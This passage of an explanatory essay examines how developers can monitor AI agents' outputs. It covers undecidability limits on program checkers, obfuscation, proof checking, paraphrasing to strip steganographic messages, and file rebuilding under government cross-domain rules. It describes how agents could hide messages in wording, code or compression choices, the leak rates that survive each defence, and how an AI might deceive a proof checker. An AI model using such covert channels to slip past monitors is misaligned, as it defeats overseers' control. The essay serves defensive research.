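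A similar argument applies to a program's actions. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether a program will ever delete the customer table. For any program P, we can build a program Q that runs P in isolation, so that P can't touch the table, and then deletes the table if P finishes. Q deletes the table if and only if P finishes, so running the checker on Q would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

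The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to analyse. It doesn't apply to properties of the text, such as whether the code contains a delete command. It also doesn't rule out questions with a time limit. The monitor can find out whether a program deletes the table within its first million steps on a given input by running those steps on a copy of the table.

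The Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab describes two goals for a program checker: soundness, which means rejecting unsafe programs, and precision, which means not rejecting safe ones. Rice's theorem implies that no automatic checker can achieve both perfectly for unrestricted programs. A checker can also return "don't know", and a monitor can remain sound by rejecting every program that gets this result, but it will then block some legitimate ones.

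### Programs written to resist reading

An author can also obfuscate a program, which means deliberately rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is hard to read. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can obfuscate every program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond what a person could learn by running it. Their proof constructed programs that reveal a secret when they are run on their own code. Anyone who has the code can do this, however scrambled it is, while someone who can only send inputs and see outputs can't.

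That result helps a monitor little, because ordinary programs don't have this weakness. Barak and his colleagues also defined a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, no fast method can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this, assuming that several well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

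In 2014 Elette Boyle, Kai-Min Chung and Rafael Pass proved that this kind of obfuscation also hides the difference between two programs that disagree on only a few inputs, provided that no fast method can find one of those inputs. In principle, an obfuscated script could total the retailer's sales correctly on every input except one secret one that no reviewer would try, and no fast reviewer could distinguish it from an obfuscated script without the exception.

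The 2021 construction is far too slow for ordinary software, and the retailer's minified script has no such protection. But the result means a developer can't count on better analysis tools to make every program legible.

### The price of refusing unclear programs

These impossibility results assume that the monitor has to judge whatever program it receives. A developer can instead require the agent to submit a program that the monitor can follow. The monitor can then reject an obfuscated script without knowing whether the script is harmful, and an honest agent can usually write a clearer one.

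Linux already applies a rule of this kind. Its eBPF feature lets developers run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a bug can crash the whole machine. Before the kernel loads a program, a verifier analyses the possible paths through it and rejects the program if it can't establish that every path is safe.

In *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues examined 72 code changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. The most common fix, used in 27 cases, was to split a program into smaller ones. One caching system needed only two programs in principle, but its developers had to write seven and limit the size of the data it could handle. In another 22 cases, developers adjusted their code so that the compiler would produce machine instructions the verifier accepted.

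Jia and colleagues found these changes by searching for keywords, so the count doesn't measure how often the verifier rejects safe programs. Such changes can also make code harder for people to read. In one case, developers had to replace a simple line of code with hand-written low-level instructions because the verifier analyzed the compiled version incorrectly. An agent that learns to satisfy an automatic monitor could likewise write code that is harder for human reviewers to read.

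The eBPF verifier also has an easier task than a monitor of AI agents. It is meant to catch programming errors that could crash or hang the kernel, so a program can pass and still do something its owner would not want.

### Files that two programs read differently

A monitor reads a file with one parser, and the recipient reads it with another. The monitor's verdict is reliable only if both parsers find the same contents, and they may not even identify the same file type. Many image viewers start at the beginning of a file and ignore anything after the picture, while ZIP programs look for a table of contents near the end. A single file can therefore be both a valid image and a valid archive, and a monitor that treats it as an image will miss the archive.

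Two parsers for the same format can also read one file differently. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ZIP specification is imprecise enough to allow this. The researchers built a tool to find such discrepancies and reported the resulting security flaws to the affected vendors, some of which, including Gmail, paid them a reward. Office documents and Android apps are also ZIP files internally, so the problem extends to them. A white paper by Alpha-Omega (2025) on the security of archive formats covers ten registered flaws. The oldest dates from 2007, but seven have 2025 registration numbers, so developers are still finding new ones.

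In the early 2010s, Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others proposed a more radical solution, language-theoretic security. They argued that a developer should define the valid inputs with a formal grammar simple enough for a program to recognise completely, and check the whole input against it before acting on any part.

Simple grammars are worth insisting on because an algorithm can decide whether two of them accept exactly the same inputs. This is true of grammars that describe only fixed patterns, such as dates, or nested structures that a parser can follow from left to right without guessing, such as matched brackets. For more general grammars, no algorithm can do this in every case, so a developer may have no way to confirm that the monitor and the recipient accept the same files.

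A plain sales table with fixed columns and one way of writing numbers would meet this standard, but ZIP and PDF files, which the retailer's customers may expect, would not. The monitor can reduce this problem by parsing the complicated file itself and releasing what it found in a simpler format, so that the recipient never receives the ambiguous original.

### Checking a proof instead of reading the program

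A monitor can sometimes check a program without understanding it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and that every program come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. A policy might require, for example, that a program use only the memory assigned to it. The method became known as proof-carrying code. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula described it as a way for any host computer to accept programs from an untrusted source, even in binary form.

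The host works out from the program itself what the proof must show, so a proof about a different program fails. It then checks the proof step by step. It doesn't have to trust the producer, verify a signature or consult anyone else.

The approach is practical because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed adding proofs to the eBPF verifier. In one of his examples, a variable can only be 0 or −134, but the verifier tracks its value only approximately. It therefore examines a path that the program could take only if the variable were −136, finds an error there and rejects a safe program. Under Sun's proposal, a solver outside the kernel proves that the program can never take that path, and a checker inside the kernel verifies the proof's 715 steps.

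Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only the checker, which has about 5,000. The largest proofs in Sun's tests, at 8.4 megabytes, took up to about three seconds to check. With proofs, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs (79%) that it had previously rejected. Proofs can therefore eliminate many of a strict monitor's false positives.

#### A proof too long to read

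AI-generated mathematics provides a much larger example. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by one of its models, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's paper is 111 pages long, but that the formal statement of the result is short and readable.

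OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called a kernel can check every step of a proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside check completed by 5 December. The auditors rebuilt the proof's 592 modules and ran its 95,910 declarations through two separate checkers, which accepted them all. Checking a proof this way does not require understanding why the argument works.

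An AI might try to deceive the checker as well as the reader. Lean's reference manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. A trusted person writes the statement and leaves the proof blank, and the AI submits a version with the proof filled in. Comparator builds this version in isolation, confirms that the statement hasn't changed, runs the proof through one or more checkers and allows only approved axioms.

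An agent can also hide information in a proof, because most theorems have many valid proofs and the agent can choose among them. If the recipient needs only the program, the monitor can check the proof, discard it and attach its own attestation that the program passed.

### The need for an exact statement

According to the manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". In the matrix result, for example, Maier notes that the paper's main theorem allows division, while the formal version covers only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The omission matters little for the exponent, but the computer checked a narrower claim than the paper makes.

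Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians noticed that one of the paper's intermediate steps also solved a different problem, open since the 1970s. OpenAI had overlooked this, which shows that a developer can publish a correct proof without knowing everything that is in it.

The same limits apply to software. In February 2026, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, described how Anthropic's Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data:

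decompress(compress(x)) = x

The theorem covered every compression level and all inputs smaller than one gigabyte. By June, Lean (2026) had published a version that lets the user choose the maximum size. A monitor that recompresses an agent's files relies on the property the theorem proves, which ensures that the recipient gets the table the monitor inspected.

But the theorem doesn't rule out hidden messages. An agent that wrote its own compressor could encode a password in its choice between equivalent encodings, and every file would still decompress correctly. To rule this out, the monitor would need a proof that the agent's compressor always produces the same bytes as an approved one. For requirements like this, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having the AI prove that its faster program is equivalent.

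Bugs can also lie outside the code that a proof covers. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which Claude ran 105 million tests on the new compression software. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses and every such proof assumes to be correct.

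A developer can write an exact requirement for memory use, decompression or a sales total, but nobody has an exact definition of "does nothing the retailer would object to". Even a program with a valid proof of memory safety could email the customer list to a stranger.

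## Experiments on paraphrasing text

A proof checker can't verify a progress report, because nobody can write an exact specification of good prose. A developer who wants to remove hidden messages from prose can rewrite it instead. Usually, a strong model that the developer doesn't fully trust does the work, and a weaker, trusted model rewords the result before anyone else receives it. The retailer's agent might write "Load times fell by 40% after I cached the weekly totals", and the paraphraser might send "Caching the weekly totals cut load times by 40%". The recipient learns the same facts, but a code that depended on the agent's wording should no longer work.

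The paraphraser is deliberately weaker than the agent. A paraphraser as capable as the agent might recognise a code and preserve it, and the developer would have as much reason to distrust it as to distrust the agent. But the weaker paraphraser still has to write well enough to keep the answer useful.

Researchers test the defence in four steps:

1. The strong model answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
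2. The trusted model rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the hiding method tries to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
4. A judge scores the answer before and after rewriting.

The last step matters because a paraphraser that replaced every answer with "OK" would remove all the hidden bits and be useless.

The paraphraser's instructions show what it can remove. Anwar and colleagues told their paraphraser to keep every fact, claim and expression of doubt, so "roughly 37%" had to stay approximate. It had to choose its own words, punctuation and paragraph breaks, and its own order wherever the original order carried no meaning.

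### The first measurements

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced this test in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They mainly worried that a model might hide reasoning steps in its own chain of thought, but the method applies equally to messages for another reader. They used 256 open-ended instructions and 254 multiple-choice maths questions. In most experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, rewrote them.

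Roger and Greenblatt wrote six programs to hide information in text, rather than waiting for a model to invent a code. They let the programs call language models, and expected the programs to hide information better than the models of the time. A paraphraser that defeated the programs would therefore probably defeat the models too.

The residual capacity was estimated from n, the length of the hidden message in bits, and f, the share of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly.

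C = n − f · log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) · log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

The formula subtracts the recipient's remaining uncertainty from the n bits that the sender tried to convey. Four bits allow 16 possible messages, so a recipient who picks the right one a sixteenth of the time is only guessing, and C is zero. If the recipient is right half the time, C is about one bit. For long messages, C is close to n multiplied by f. The formula treats every imperfect message as completely scrambled, so it understates the leak if the recipient can recover part of a message. Two other ways of estimating capacity gave similar results.

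Some methods of hiding information in text carried several bits per answer before paraphrasing, without a noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, almost all carried fewer than two bits, and only those that damaged the answers most carried more than one. Roger and Greenblatt put the limit at about 3 bits per kilobyte (1,000 characters) of text.

For comparison, the researchers measured the entropy of open-ended answers from a small Llama 2 model at about 783 bits each. A perfectly hidden message in such an answer could carry at most that much, and two bits is less than 0.3% of it. However, the six methods carried far less than this maximum even before rewriting, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a denser code would survive.

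At 3 bits per kilobyte, leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about 85 kilobytes of text, or roughly 14,000 words. A six-digit PIN takes less than 7 kilobytes. The defence would considerably slow leaks from a single agent, but small leaks add up across many answers, so the developer would also need to limit total leakage.

#### The cost in quality, money and time

Roger and Greenblatt measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred an answer to a reference answer from an older model. Paraphrasing barely changed the score on the maths questions, where they judged the written working and ignored whether the final answer was correct. It reduced the score on the open-ended instructions by 8%. They expect larger losses when the exact wording matters, as in poetry or in editing a text for clarity.

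Roger and Greenblatt checked whether the paraphraser was ignoring GPT-4's answer and solving the maths problem itself, which would mean the developer was paying for a strong model and getting a weak one. They compared the paraphrases with several kinds of replacement, including one in which GPT-3.5 wrote its own working and then attached GPT-4's final answer. The paraphrases scored higher than all the replacements and kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5.

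At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5 added about 5% to the cost of running the model. It added about 50% to the delay, because GPT-3.5 had to write the text a second time and was only twice as fast as GPT-4. Both figures depend on how the two models compare in price and speed. A much faster paraphraser would add less delay, but faster models are often weaker, which could reduce quality.

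#### Rare failures

A paraphraser that usually works can still leak a lot if each failure lets a long message through. Made-up acronyms caused this problem, since a paraphraser may not know whether an unfamiliar acronym is a real term that it has to keep. Suppose the paraphraser and the recipient each notice a hidden n-bit string with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the recipient notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the average leak is about

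n · q · (1 − q)

With a 30-bit string and a paraphraser that notices it 90% of the time, that is still 2.7 bits per answer.

Roger and Greenblatt added a second check, which used GPT-3.5 to rate how suspicious each answer looked and penalised the most suspicious ones. This ruled out the blatant acronyms and reduced how much information could be hidden. A more cautious version of the encoding, which left out the hidden message whenever the answer looked suspicious, avoided the penalty and still conveyed an average of two bits.

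### What a paraphraser cannot safely change

Roger and Greenblatt describe two kinds of failure. In the first, the paraphraser understands the text but can't produce a good replacement. When an agent illustrates an abstract idea with an example, its choice of example can carry information, and a weaker model may not be able to think of another that works as well. A large prime number for a cryptographic program is a more extreme case. The paraphraser may suspect that the agent chose the number to convey something, but it can't reword a number and may not be able to generate a suitable new one.

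In the second kind of failure, the paraphraser doesn't understand the text well enough to know what it can change. For example, a program may call two functions one after the other. If the order is arbitrary, the paraphraser should choose its own, but if it isn't, swapping the calls breaks the program. Telling the two cases apart can require detailed knowledge of the whole codebase.

The suggested remedy is to discourage outputs that are hard to paraphrase. An evaluator could penalise an agent for using an unusual example when a standard one exists, or for using a prime number that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could reduce the number of arbitrary choices. This would be a mild form of rejecting whatever the monitor can't read, and it shares the drawback of penalising an agent that has a good reason for its unusual example.

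*Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) found that messages hidden in a text's meaning survive ordinary paraphrasing better than messages hidden in its wording, but that a paraphraser told what to neutralize removes much of what is hidden in the meaning.

Roger and Greenblatt also excluded hiding methods that exploited quirks of one particular paraphraser, reasoning that a developer could train the paraphraser after fixing the agent's weights. That assumption is reasonable for a developer who does this training, but Roger and Greenblatt left the training to future work. They warn that the best available model may become much more capable than the best model a developer can trust, in which case paraphrasing could reduce quality too much.

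### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

Rewriting damages some legitimate text, so a developer may prefer to rewrite only the outputs that a detector flags. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) compared this policy with rewriting every output. Dimgba and Williams generated 160 ordinary responses with two open models of about seven billion parameters, small by current standards, and made copies with three types of hidden message. The first type hid the message in the model's choice among likely words at each point, the second in synonyms, and the third in invisible characters. The main comparison used the 104 responses that could carry all three.

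The detector combined 17 measurements, such as the probability that two other models assigned to the text. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters. The system removed any such characters, used a model with two billion parameters to rewrite whatever else the detector flagged, and released the remaining responses unchanged. Dimgba and Williams tried the detector at a sensitive setting and at a strict one meant to flag only 1% of clean responses. The table gives the results out of 104 responses of each kind.

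| Policy | Word-choice messages stopped | Synonym messages stopped | Invisible-character messages stopped | Clean responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every response | 104 | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| Treat flagged responses, sensitive setting | 104 | 72 | 104 | 35 |
| Treat flagged responses, strict setting | 51 | 1 | 104 | 1 |

The same rewriter stopped 103 synonym messages under one policy but only one under another. At the strict setting, the detector sent the rewriter only one of the 104 messages, so a better rewriter would not have helped.

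The detector's overall score did little to reveal this. Given one response with a hidden message and one without, the detector ranked them correctly about 90% of the time. That average included the invisible characters, which the scanner always caught. For synonyms alone the figure was 73%, and guessing would give 50%. A developer who buys or builds a detector should therefore check its results on each type of message separately, at the setting that will be used.

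The number of messages stopped is also an incomplete measure, because the messages differed greatly in length. Each synonym message carried between one and four bits, so the 103 that got past the strict setting leaked at most 412 bits. The word-choice messages carried about one bit per token in responses of 56 to 272 tokens, so the 53 that got through leaked at least about 3,000 bits. One long response could have carried nearly all, or even all, of a 256-bit key. For a developer worried about stolen keys, missing half of the word-choice messages is more serious than missing almost all of the synonym messages.

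#### The choice for a developer

No detector can find a perfectly hidden message, so a developer who relies on detection is assuming that the sender will hide messages badly enough to be caught. Rewriting every output doesn't require this assumption.

But a monitor that rewrites everything changes every legitimate output, and in that sense each one is a false positive. How much this matters depends on how badly the rewriting damages each output, which Dimgba and Williams measured only roughly. In a smaller test with 48 clean responses, the system rewrote 16. On an automatic score of similarity to the original, where 1 means the same, those 16 averaged 0.96, and the lowest scored 0.92. The average over all 48 was 0.99, but this included the 32 that the system had left alone. These scores don't show whether the rewriter changed a date or dropped an instruction. The same small model did both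 the rewriting and the scoring, and no person read the results.

A developer could avoid part of this dilemma by choosing which outputs to paraphrase based on their type instead of how suspicious they look. The exact wording of an agent's routine progress notes doesn't matter, so the paraphraser can rewrite all of them. A contract or a letter to a customer may need its exact words. The developer could exempt those documents, require a person to approve them, and limit how many an agent can send. This would set a known maximum on how much could leak through the exempt documents, which a detector can't do.

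Dimgba and Williams tested whether a rewriter that varies its output at random is harder to plan around than one that always rewrites a text the same way. The random rewriter had no advantage. Ten of 312 synonym messages (3%) survived it, compared with one of 104 for the fixed rewriter. They also let a sender switch to another type of message after a failure. Against the fixed rewriter, the number of bits getting through per round rose from 10 to 19 over four rounds. The gain over a sender who never switched came from only six of the 48 responses and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

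The sender in this test could only choose from a fixed catalogue of methods, so a sender that could invent new ones might do better. Both the sender and the defender were small models. The gap between the two policies probably doesn't depend on these details, since a rewriter can't act on text that never reaches it, but the percentages could be very different for a commercial agent.

### Paraphrasing code

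An agent writing code makes many arbitrary choices, and a single mistake in rewriting that code can break it. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, provide useful evidence on how much a rewriter removes. They designed a watermark, a hidden 24-bit label that identifies which model wrote a program, and tried to make it survive changes to the code. The label depended on naming styles and on choices between equivalent expressions, such as a + b and b + a.

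Reformatting the code removed none of the label, so a canonical form that only standardizes the layout and deletes the comments would do nothing to close this kind of channel.

Complete rewriting was much more effective. Choi and colleagues asked five models to refactor 250 marked Python files, that is, to restructure the code without changing its behaviour.

| Rewriting model | Files in which the label survived |
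|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo often renamed some variables and left others alone, so part of the original pattern remained. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, a 24-bit message that survives a third of the time amounts to about 7 bits per file, compared with less than 0.3 bits for the other four models. Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5 Turbo as their trusted paraphraser, and it was good enough for short prose answers but not for code. A developer who wants to paraphrase code may need a stronger model, which would be harder to trust.

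Choi and colleagues did not design their label to withstand a complete rewrite, and they argue that no label of this type can. In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a much shorter label, of four bits, to withstand rewriting by language models. They tested it against five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their decoder still read about 75% of the bits correctly after rewriting, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors were independent, this would amount to slightly less than one bit of information per program. So a channel designed to withstand rewriting can survive in code. It carried very little information in these short programs, but a large codebase with thousands of functions could carry much more in total.

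The paraphraser's instructions made a large difference here as well. Zhang and colleagues tested an early version of the label against four sets of instructions, each allowing broader changes than the last. All four bits survived in 57% of programs under the mildest instructions, which mainly changed individual variables and expressions, and in 31% under the broadest, which also changed loops and the order of operations. Guessing would get all four bits right in 6% of programs.

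#### Broken programs

A thorough rewrite also has more chances to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues counted only rewritten programs that passed their tests, so their results don't show how many the models broke. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured this in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*. They asked six models to refactor short Python programs, and to return the original if they couldn't change it safely. A tool then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. If any output differed, the rewrite had changed the program's behaviour.

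Between 19% and 35% of the rewrites changed the program's behaviour, depending on the model. GPT-4o did best. These figures leave out rewrites that failed to compile or took too long to run. The rate was 32% for the longer programs and 22% for the simplest set.

The tests that came with the programs missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites, or about 22%. If every correct rewrite passes those tests and a developer releases every rewrite that passes, about 7% of the released programs would behave differently from what the agent wrote. Few companies would accept that rate just to remove a few hidden bits from each file.

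The six models are old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. Dristi and Dwyer also asked for faster or simpler code, which may be riskier than asking for the same code in different words. But the programs were short, and an agent working on a company's software would change far more complicated ones. A developer who paraphrases code therefore needs to compare the old and new versions on many inputs, as Dristi and Dwyer did. This adds computing time to every code change.

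### Long agent tasks

Roger and Greenblatt tested single answers, but an agent may write hundreds of notes and commands during one job and rely on its earlier notes in later steps, so small errors could build up. If each paraphrase had a 1% chance of changing something important, the chance of at least one such change in 100 steps would be 63%. Delays would also add up. At the two models' relative speeds in 2023, a job in which the strong model spent four hours writing would take six hours if the paraphraser had to finish each step before the next began.

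The nearest measurements for long tasks come from experiments in which researchers deleted an agent's earlier reasoning to save space. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that deleting all of it at one point in an office task reduced the agent's score from 0.87 to 0.81 and led it to write about four times as much new reasoning. In another comparison, keeping only the latest piece of reasoning preserved the full score, while deleting only that piece reduced it to 0.76. Once the agent had saved its code to disk, deleting the reasoning didn't affect the score, although the agent again wrote more reasoning.

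*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) provides similar evidence. In tasks of eight and 16 turns, a small Qwen model benefited greatly from writing out its reasoning at each turn and less from keeping the reasoning from earlier turns. The model wrote about 8,300 characters per turn without its earlier reasoning and about 3,600 with it.

A paraphraser keeps the meaning of the notes, so it should do less harm than deletion. These results suggest that paraphrasing an agent's older notes would be fairly safe, especially once the important content is in files. Paraphrasing the latest note is riskier, because the agent depends on it most. But the comparison is indirect, and a bad paraphrase can give the agent a false statement to act on, which deletion never does. The files that make the notes dispensable are also artifacts, so the developer would have to rewrite or check those instead.

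### Models that nobody told to hide anything

In all the tests of the defence, researchers had put the hidden messages in the text themselves. The tests can therefore measure how much of a known code gets past a given paraphraser and what drawbacks the paraphrasing has, but not how often a commercial agent hides anything, or whether it ever does.

These experiments may well overstate the danger from current models. Roger and Greenblatt point out that their programs could do long calculations, and that the sender and recipient agreed on a method in advance. A model acting alone has neither advantage. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 2,000 examples to store one intermediate result in a simple code and use it later in the same answer. In two of six training runs, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately, even though the examples showed it exactly what to do.

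In a test closer to the everyday case, OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their chain of thought. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often noted in their reasoning that they were failing. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with further training and longer thinking. A model that can't control the style of its reasoning when asked is unlikely to be able to hide a precise message in it. These results apply to reasoning, and a model presumably has much more control over its finished reports and code, which make up most of what a legibility rule covers.

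The tests could also understate the danger. Roger and Greenblatt warn that a model trained for a long time with reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from rewards, might discover regularities of language that no researcher would think to use. The paraphraser would then be untested against the model's code.

A developer can look for a hidden code in a model's working with the paraphrase test that Anwar and colleagues tried, which checks whether rewording the working makes the model's answers worse. Roger and Greenblatt cite a 2023 experiment by Lanham and coworkers in which the exact wording made little difference to models solving maths and logic problems, so those models were probably not relying on hidden reasoning. A fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret, since the paraphraser may have introduced errors or an unfamiliar style. The test can find only hidden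 content that the model needs for its own answer, so it could miss a message meant for another agent, which the paraphrase could remove without affecting the answer.

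## Tests and official practice in rebuilding files and images

A chart or a spreadsheet contains little wording to paraphrase, but its format usually has a published specification that sets out what each part of the file is for. A monitor can use the specification to rewrite the file in three steps:

1. Parse the agent's file into its parts.
2. Keep the parts with a known purpose, such as the pixels of a picture, and discard everything else.
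3. Write a fresh file from the remaining parts with the monitor's own software.

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues security techniques, calls this content rebuild. Rebuilding the retailer's PNG chart removes the optional text fields but copies the pixels exactly, along with any message hidden in the colours. To remove that message, the monitor has to change the pixels, which can reduce the picture's quality.

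A malicious file can exploit a bug in the parser that reads it. Everfox, a security company, suggests using one machine to extract a description of the document and another to build a new PDF from that description. The second machine has a much simpler job, so it is harder to attack.

The parser also has to tolerate imperfect files, because malformed and partial PDFs are common in ordinary traffic. According to Lantern's summary of the 2015 paper *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*, a test that flagged structurally invalid PDFs had false positive rates of up to 43% on university networks. A rebuilder can often repair an invalid file, whereas a monitor that can only accept or reject files would have to block it.

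### Network wardens

Researchers first applied this idea to network traffic. Fisk and colleagues noted in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (2002) that people had discussed wardens that alter messages for nearly two decades, but nobody had published a working one for networks. They studied how to build one into a firewall, and concentrated on internet packets because the rules of the internet define what each field in a packet means, whereas no such rules determine which details of a picture matter. In a packet, the warden can safely overwrite any field that the receiving computer ignores.

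Fisk and colleagues introduced the term Minimal Requisite Fidelity for a level of accuracy that users accept but that destroys covert communication. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a system in which all traffic passes through wardens that reduce it to this level. The right level depends on the recipient. A manager glancing at a sales chart needs to see which bar is tallest, while a researcher measuring colours needs the exact pixel values. A developer therefore has to specify who will use an artifact, as well as who will monitor it.

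*A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) gives a later result that favours the warden when the sender and recipient have no shared secret key, for example because they are still trying to agree on one. The number of errors the warden must introduce to disrupt their channel grows no faster than the square root of the file's size. If the file becomes 100 times larger, the warden needs at most about ten times as many errors, so a smaller share of the file has to change. This doesn't help against agents that already share a key.

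### Rules for moving files between government networks

Defence and intelligence agencies already place monitors between networks with different levels of secrecy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2021) uses the term cross domain solution for technology that lets organisations share information across such networks.

These systems handle both imports and exports. An imported file might attack the receiving computer, while an exported file might contain information that should have stayed inside. Logiq, a British consultancy, points out that a technically clean file can still be an unacceptable release. An agent's outputs are mostly exports, but officials wrote much of their advice on rebuilding files to guard against malicious imports.

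*Content Filtering* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), comes close to a legibility rule. It says that agencies should unpack archives, decrypt encrypted content and block any file they can't inspect. It ranks converting a file to another format above sanitising it, which means removing the risky parts and keeping the rest. The table lists its four examples of conversion and what a recipient is likely to lose in each.

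| Original | Converted to | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Word document | PDF | Easy editing |
| PowerPoint presentation | A series of JPEG images | Animations, speaker notes and selectable text |
| Excel spreadsheet | Comma-separated values (CSV) | Formulas, charts and formatting |
| PDF document | Plain text | Layout and pictures |

The first conversion is weak protection against hidden data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned, in guidance quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSA Redacting with Confidence* (2006), that converting a Word document to PDF does not automatically remove all its sensitive metadata. A conversion helps most when the new format can hold little besides the visible content, as with CSV.

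GCSB recommends conversion but doesn't require it. For classified systems, its binding rules include a list of permitted file types and checks that the content fits an approved format. The Australian manual, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1287* and *ISM-1293*, requires files that pass through a gateway between networks to be sanitised. It also requires the gateway to decrypt encrypted files so that it can check them.

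The NSA published at least 20 guides between 2010 and 2018 on inspecting individual file formats, from office documents to video and fingerprint images. The guides go through each format part by part, looking for content that could attack a computer, hide data or disclose something by accident. Even strict formats need this inspection, since the standard for one type of military imagery is precise down to the byte but still has optional and variable-length fields that could hide information.

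The catalogue also suggests how much work rebuilding takes, since each format needs its own analysis and software, and an agent can write files in hundreds of formats. A list of permitted formats makes the work manageable, but any task that needs another format has to wait for an exception. Rebuilding can also remove features from files in a permitted format. The NSA's procedure for cleaning PDFs, for example, produces a static document without fillable forms, layers, calculations or embedded media, so an agent could not use it to deliver a working order form.

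Britain's older pattern for imports, restated in the vendor brochure *Secure UK government networks & systems*, is to convert complex files into simple ones and then verify the result. In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Cross domain approach and architecture*, which rejects the idea that a single appliance at the boundary can eliminate risk. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC now describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, and the NCSC will gradually replace its old import and export patterns.

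### Human release

Rebuilding a file doesn't determine whether its visible contents should leave the network, and officials largely leave that decision to people. GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025) requires a designated trusted source to approve every transfer from a classified system to a less sensitive one. Automatic checks are more useful for "highly formatted" text, such as a table with fixed columns, because such text is less likely to contain hidden data. For other material, a person should decide whenever software can't determine the classification.

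The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require a trustworthy source to review and digitally sign everything that leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. Staff must quarantine files that fail a check, and must verify the complete transfer logs at least monthly. The September 2026 edition allows the chief information security officer to authorise systems as well as people as trustworthy sources, so an automated monitor could in principle take this role. People could not easily do it for a busy company's agents. If the agents produced 10,000 outputs a day, reviewing each for two minutes would take more than 330 hours.

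Human reviewers also miss hidden data, even when nobody hid it deliberately. The Cabinet Office's *Information Security Review* (2025) identified hidden personal data in spreadsheets as one of three common themes in a series of British government data incidents. For *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021), Adhatarao and Lauradoux collected 39,664 PDFs published by 75 security agencies. Only seven of the agencies sanitised any of their files, and 65% of the sanitised files still contained sensitive information.

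If the monitor converts a file before a person reviews it, and releases only the converted version, the reviewer can see far more of what the recipient will get. Government Security Guidance's *How to Publish Information Safely* advises British officials that exporting data to a simple format such as CSV can reveal information they would otherwise disclose by mistake. A person still can't see tiny differences in colour, so inspecting images manually, as GCSB advises, protects against visible secrets but not steganography.

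### A monitor for AI agents

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) adapts many of these ideas to AI agents. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that designed the monitor, and the results come from the company's own tests.

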